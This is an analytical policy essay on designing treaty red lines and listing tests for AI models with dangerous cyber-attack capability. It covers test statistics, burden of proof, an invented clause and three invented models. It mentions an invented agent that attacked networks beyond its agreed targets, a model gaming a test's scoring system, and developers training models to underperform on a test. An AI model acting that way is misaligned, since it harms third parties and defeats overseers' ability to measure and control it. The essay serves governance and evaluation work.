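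According to Scholefield and colleagues, the researcher Luca Righetti thinks a model that passes a test for a dangerous capability is not necessarily dangerous, although one that fails is probably safe in that respect. For example, a model can answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon.

How much a pass or a failure shows depends on the test. Failure is reassuring if the test was easy and the evaluators tried hard to help the model pass, but it means little if the test was hard and the software around the model was poor. Passing a quiz is weak evidence of danger. Taking over a simulated network is stronger evidence because the task is close to the hazard itself. Righetti recommends starting from a result that would convince policymakers and working backwards to a practical test.

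### Red lines and the burden of proof

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign with more than 300 prominent signatories, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions that apply under any circumstances. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit certain risks instead of managing them.

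The campaign's example for cyber attacks would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. These include agents that can carry out a whole attack on a hardened target, or find and exploit unknown flaws consistently faster than defenders can fix them. The campaign endorses no particular wording and leaves scientists and diplomats to define terms such as "uncontrolled" and "hardened".

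This example depends on what an agent can do, which suits AI better than a clause about purpose. The protocol on blinding lasers covers weapons "specifically designed" to blind people, and a laser weapon's design is usually good evidence of its use. But a general-purpose model may learn to attack networks because its developer taught it to program. Scher and colleagues avoided this wording partly because it would not stop someone from creating a dangerous system by accident.

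According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), participants in the international debate on red lines largely expect developers to show, before release, that a model lacks a dangerous capability. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, also puts the onus on developers.

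No developer can fully meet that burden by testing. If a model fails all of 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would expect ten successes. Someone has to decide what rate is acceptable, so when a red line has no number, the officials who apply it tend to set one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree about a model, but most red lines are still far from that specific.

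Omitting a numerical cutoff does not guarantee agreement either. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries at talks in Geneva in November wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons quickly. The talks required consensus, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Governments gave themselves two more years to propose rules, which need not be binding. In a declaration from Paris on 9 November, governments and companies including Anthropic and OpenAI backed independent evaluations of AI models, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement.

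### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that regulators of frontier AI start mainly with broad principles, closely monitor how developers comply, quickly build expertise, and write more rules over time. They reason that the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are young, and regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can prescribe them. They accept that more rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

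Their advice mainly concerns what developers must do, whereas a listing test determines which models those duties cover. A law could combine a broad duty to keep dangerous models secure with a precise test for which models count. Their plan is also harder to follow in a treaty, because there may be no regulator close enough to the companies to watch them. The case for changing the test as knowledge grows is stronger. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind also expects capability thresholds to change through regular reassessment.

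Reassessments should keep the baseline fixed, however. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that many developers measure only the risk a model adds to some baseline, so total risk can grow unnoticed if the baseline moves. If each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth successor could be about 2.6 times as risky as the first model.

Definitions based on the state of the art, like the EU's, have a similar weakness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best. This is a sensible way to choose whom to audit, but it tracks a fixed danger poorly because the cutoff moves as the best systems improve.

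### An illustrative criterion for cyber attacks

The following text and the test it names are invented for illustration. In this example, a developer may not release a model that meets the criterion until reviewers have approved its safeguards.

> A model meets this criterion if it takes full control of the simulated network in Reference Network Test 3 in at least 20 of 100 attempts, without human help. An independent evaluator runs the test with the model's safeguards switched off, using trial runs to find the software that gets the best results from the model and then making 100 fresh attempts with that software. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens. The developer reports all its own runs of the test, and any party may request a new test if better software appears. Under the evidence rule, a model also meets this criterion, whatever its score, if incident records, expert-led tests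 or its attacks on the test's own scoring system reliably show that it can take over defended networks without human direction. The committee publishes its decision within 60 days, gives reasons and answers the evidence on the other side. If it relies on the evidence rule, it states what finding would have changed its conclusion. The cutoff of 20 successes lapses on 31 December 2028 unless two-thirds of the parties vote to renew or replace it. The evidence rule continues to apply, and models already on the list stay there until the committee reviews them.

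The criterion requires a 20% success rate over 100 attempts because ten attempts would misclassify too many models. A model with a true success rate of 10% would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in ten attempts, but it would reach 20 successes in 100 attempts only about once in 500 tests. A model with a true rate of 30% would fall short of 20 successes in 100 attempts about once in 100 tests.

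The fresh attempts in paragraph 2 prevent the less obvious error of testing a model with five pieces of software and taking the best result, which would often put the model on the list through luck. A model with a true success rate of 15% with each piece of software has about an 11% chance of reaching 20 successes with a particular one, but a 43% chance of doing so with at least one of the five.

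### Three invented models

Alder is a general coding model that takes over the network in 64 of 100 attempts. Nobody has reported any incidents.

Birch is an agent that companies use to test their own security. It succeeds in 9 of 100 attempts. But records from three customers show that it went beyond its agreed targets and took control of other companies' defended networks without being instructed to.

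Cedar is a general assistant that succeeds in 12 of 100 attempts with the software its developer supplies. A month after Cedar's release, a university group publishes software that raises this to 37 of 100.

| Form of clause | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | Listed | Not listed | Depends on which software the rules specify |
| Rebuttable presumption | Listed unless the developer rebuts | Not listed | If the 37 counts, listed unless the developer rebuts |
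| Cutoff or other evidence | Listed | Listed if the records are reliable | Probably listed, on one ground or the other |
| Expert judgment | Almost certainly listed | Probably listed if the records are reliable | Probably listed |
| Purpose clause | Not listed; its purpose is to write software | Arguable; it attacks networks, but is meant to have permission | Not listed |
| Illustrative criterion | Listed | Listed if the records are reliable | Listed if fresh attempts confirm the score |

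The purpose clause does not cover Alder, the most capable attacker of the three, and comes closest to covering Birch, which has the lowest score. The campaign's wording about what an agent can do would probably cover Alder, though someone would still have to decide whether its release was uncontrolled.

The alternative-evidence clause adds a way to handle cases like Birch, whose low score may mean that the test network differs from the ones it attacked. A presumption would not help, because a low score gives Birch's developer nothing to rebut.

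A new test would probably confirm Cedar's second score. But if its developer had let anyone download the model, listing it a month later would not remove the copies. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that such models may warrant a lower threshold for some requirements, because developers cannot withdraw them and other people can train them further.

### Political bargaining over a flexible clause

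A government whose leading company made Birch could argue that the customers' records are unreliable or that a person directed the attacks. Its allies on the committee might agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The Stockholm committee's votes on endosulfan suggest this worry is realistic.

Three parts of the wording reduce the risk. Paragraph 3 limits the kinds of evidence that count, so a government cannot put a rival's model on the list just by calling it dangerous. Paragraph 4 requires the committee to respond to contrary evidence, as the EU courts require. It also requires members to say what would have changed their minds, which is hard to do convincingly if they chose the result first.

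Limiting the kinds of evidence a test accepts can exclude useful data. If Annex D had accepted only tests on fish, the committee could not have used the polar bear data on PFOS. Drafters could let the parties vote to add new kinds of evidence, provided the addition applies only to later cases.

### Evasion and outdated numbers

A developer could train a model to do badly on the named test without removing its skills. The illustration partly addresses this by using an independent evaluator and accepting other evidence. Stronger wording would keep some versions of the network secret, forbid training intended to lower the score, and let the evaluator train the model further to find hidden skills.

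The number will also go out of date. Companies will improve their defences, so taking over the old network will become weaker evidence of danger, and descriptions of the test may leak into training data. A renewal date at least forces someone to check the number. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a survey for ACUS in which American agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so.

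But Finke warns that an expiry date gives lobbyists a deadline to work toward, and that developers who expect a limit to end can prepare for that day. If renewing a number required consensus, one government could end it even if it still worked, just as the consensus rule for amending Annex D lets one government keep an outdated number in force. A two-thirds vote avoids both problems, though a powerful country that lost the vote might leave the treaty.

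Two years may also be too long if the test leaks in the first month. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body change a compute limit immediately when delay posed a security risk. The change would end after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto. A similar power could let officials replace a compromised test.

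### Whether a hybrid inherits both faults

To some extent it does. In the illustration, developers have a reason to aim for 19 successes, and governments can bargain over both paragraph 3 and the renewal.

The best defense of the hybrid test is that each fault affects fewer cases. Suppose that of 50 models, 38 score below 5 and have no incidents, seven score above 40, and five are disputed. The hybrid leaves only those five open to argument, while a clause based wholly on expert judgment leaves all 50 open. A fixed cutoff would settle the five quickly but probably get some of them wrong. The hybrid's advantage shrinks if many developers aim just below its cutoff, as chip makers did.

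The alternative-evidence clause can add Birch to the list, but it cannot remove a harmless model that did well because the test network was too easy. In the illustration, the later review has to correct that error, which takes up the developer's time. If meeting the criterion led directly to a permanent ban, the drafters would also need to let the developer rebut the result.
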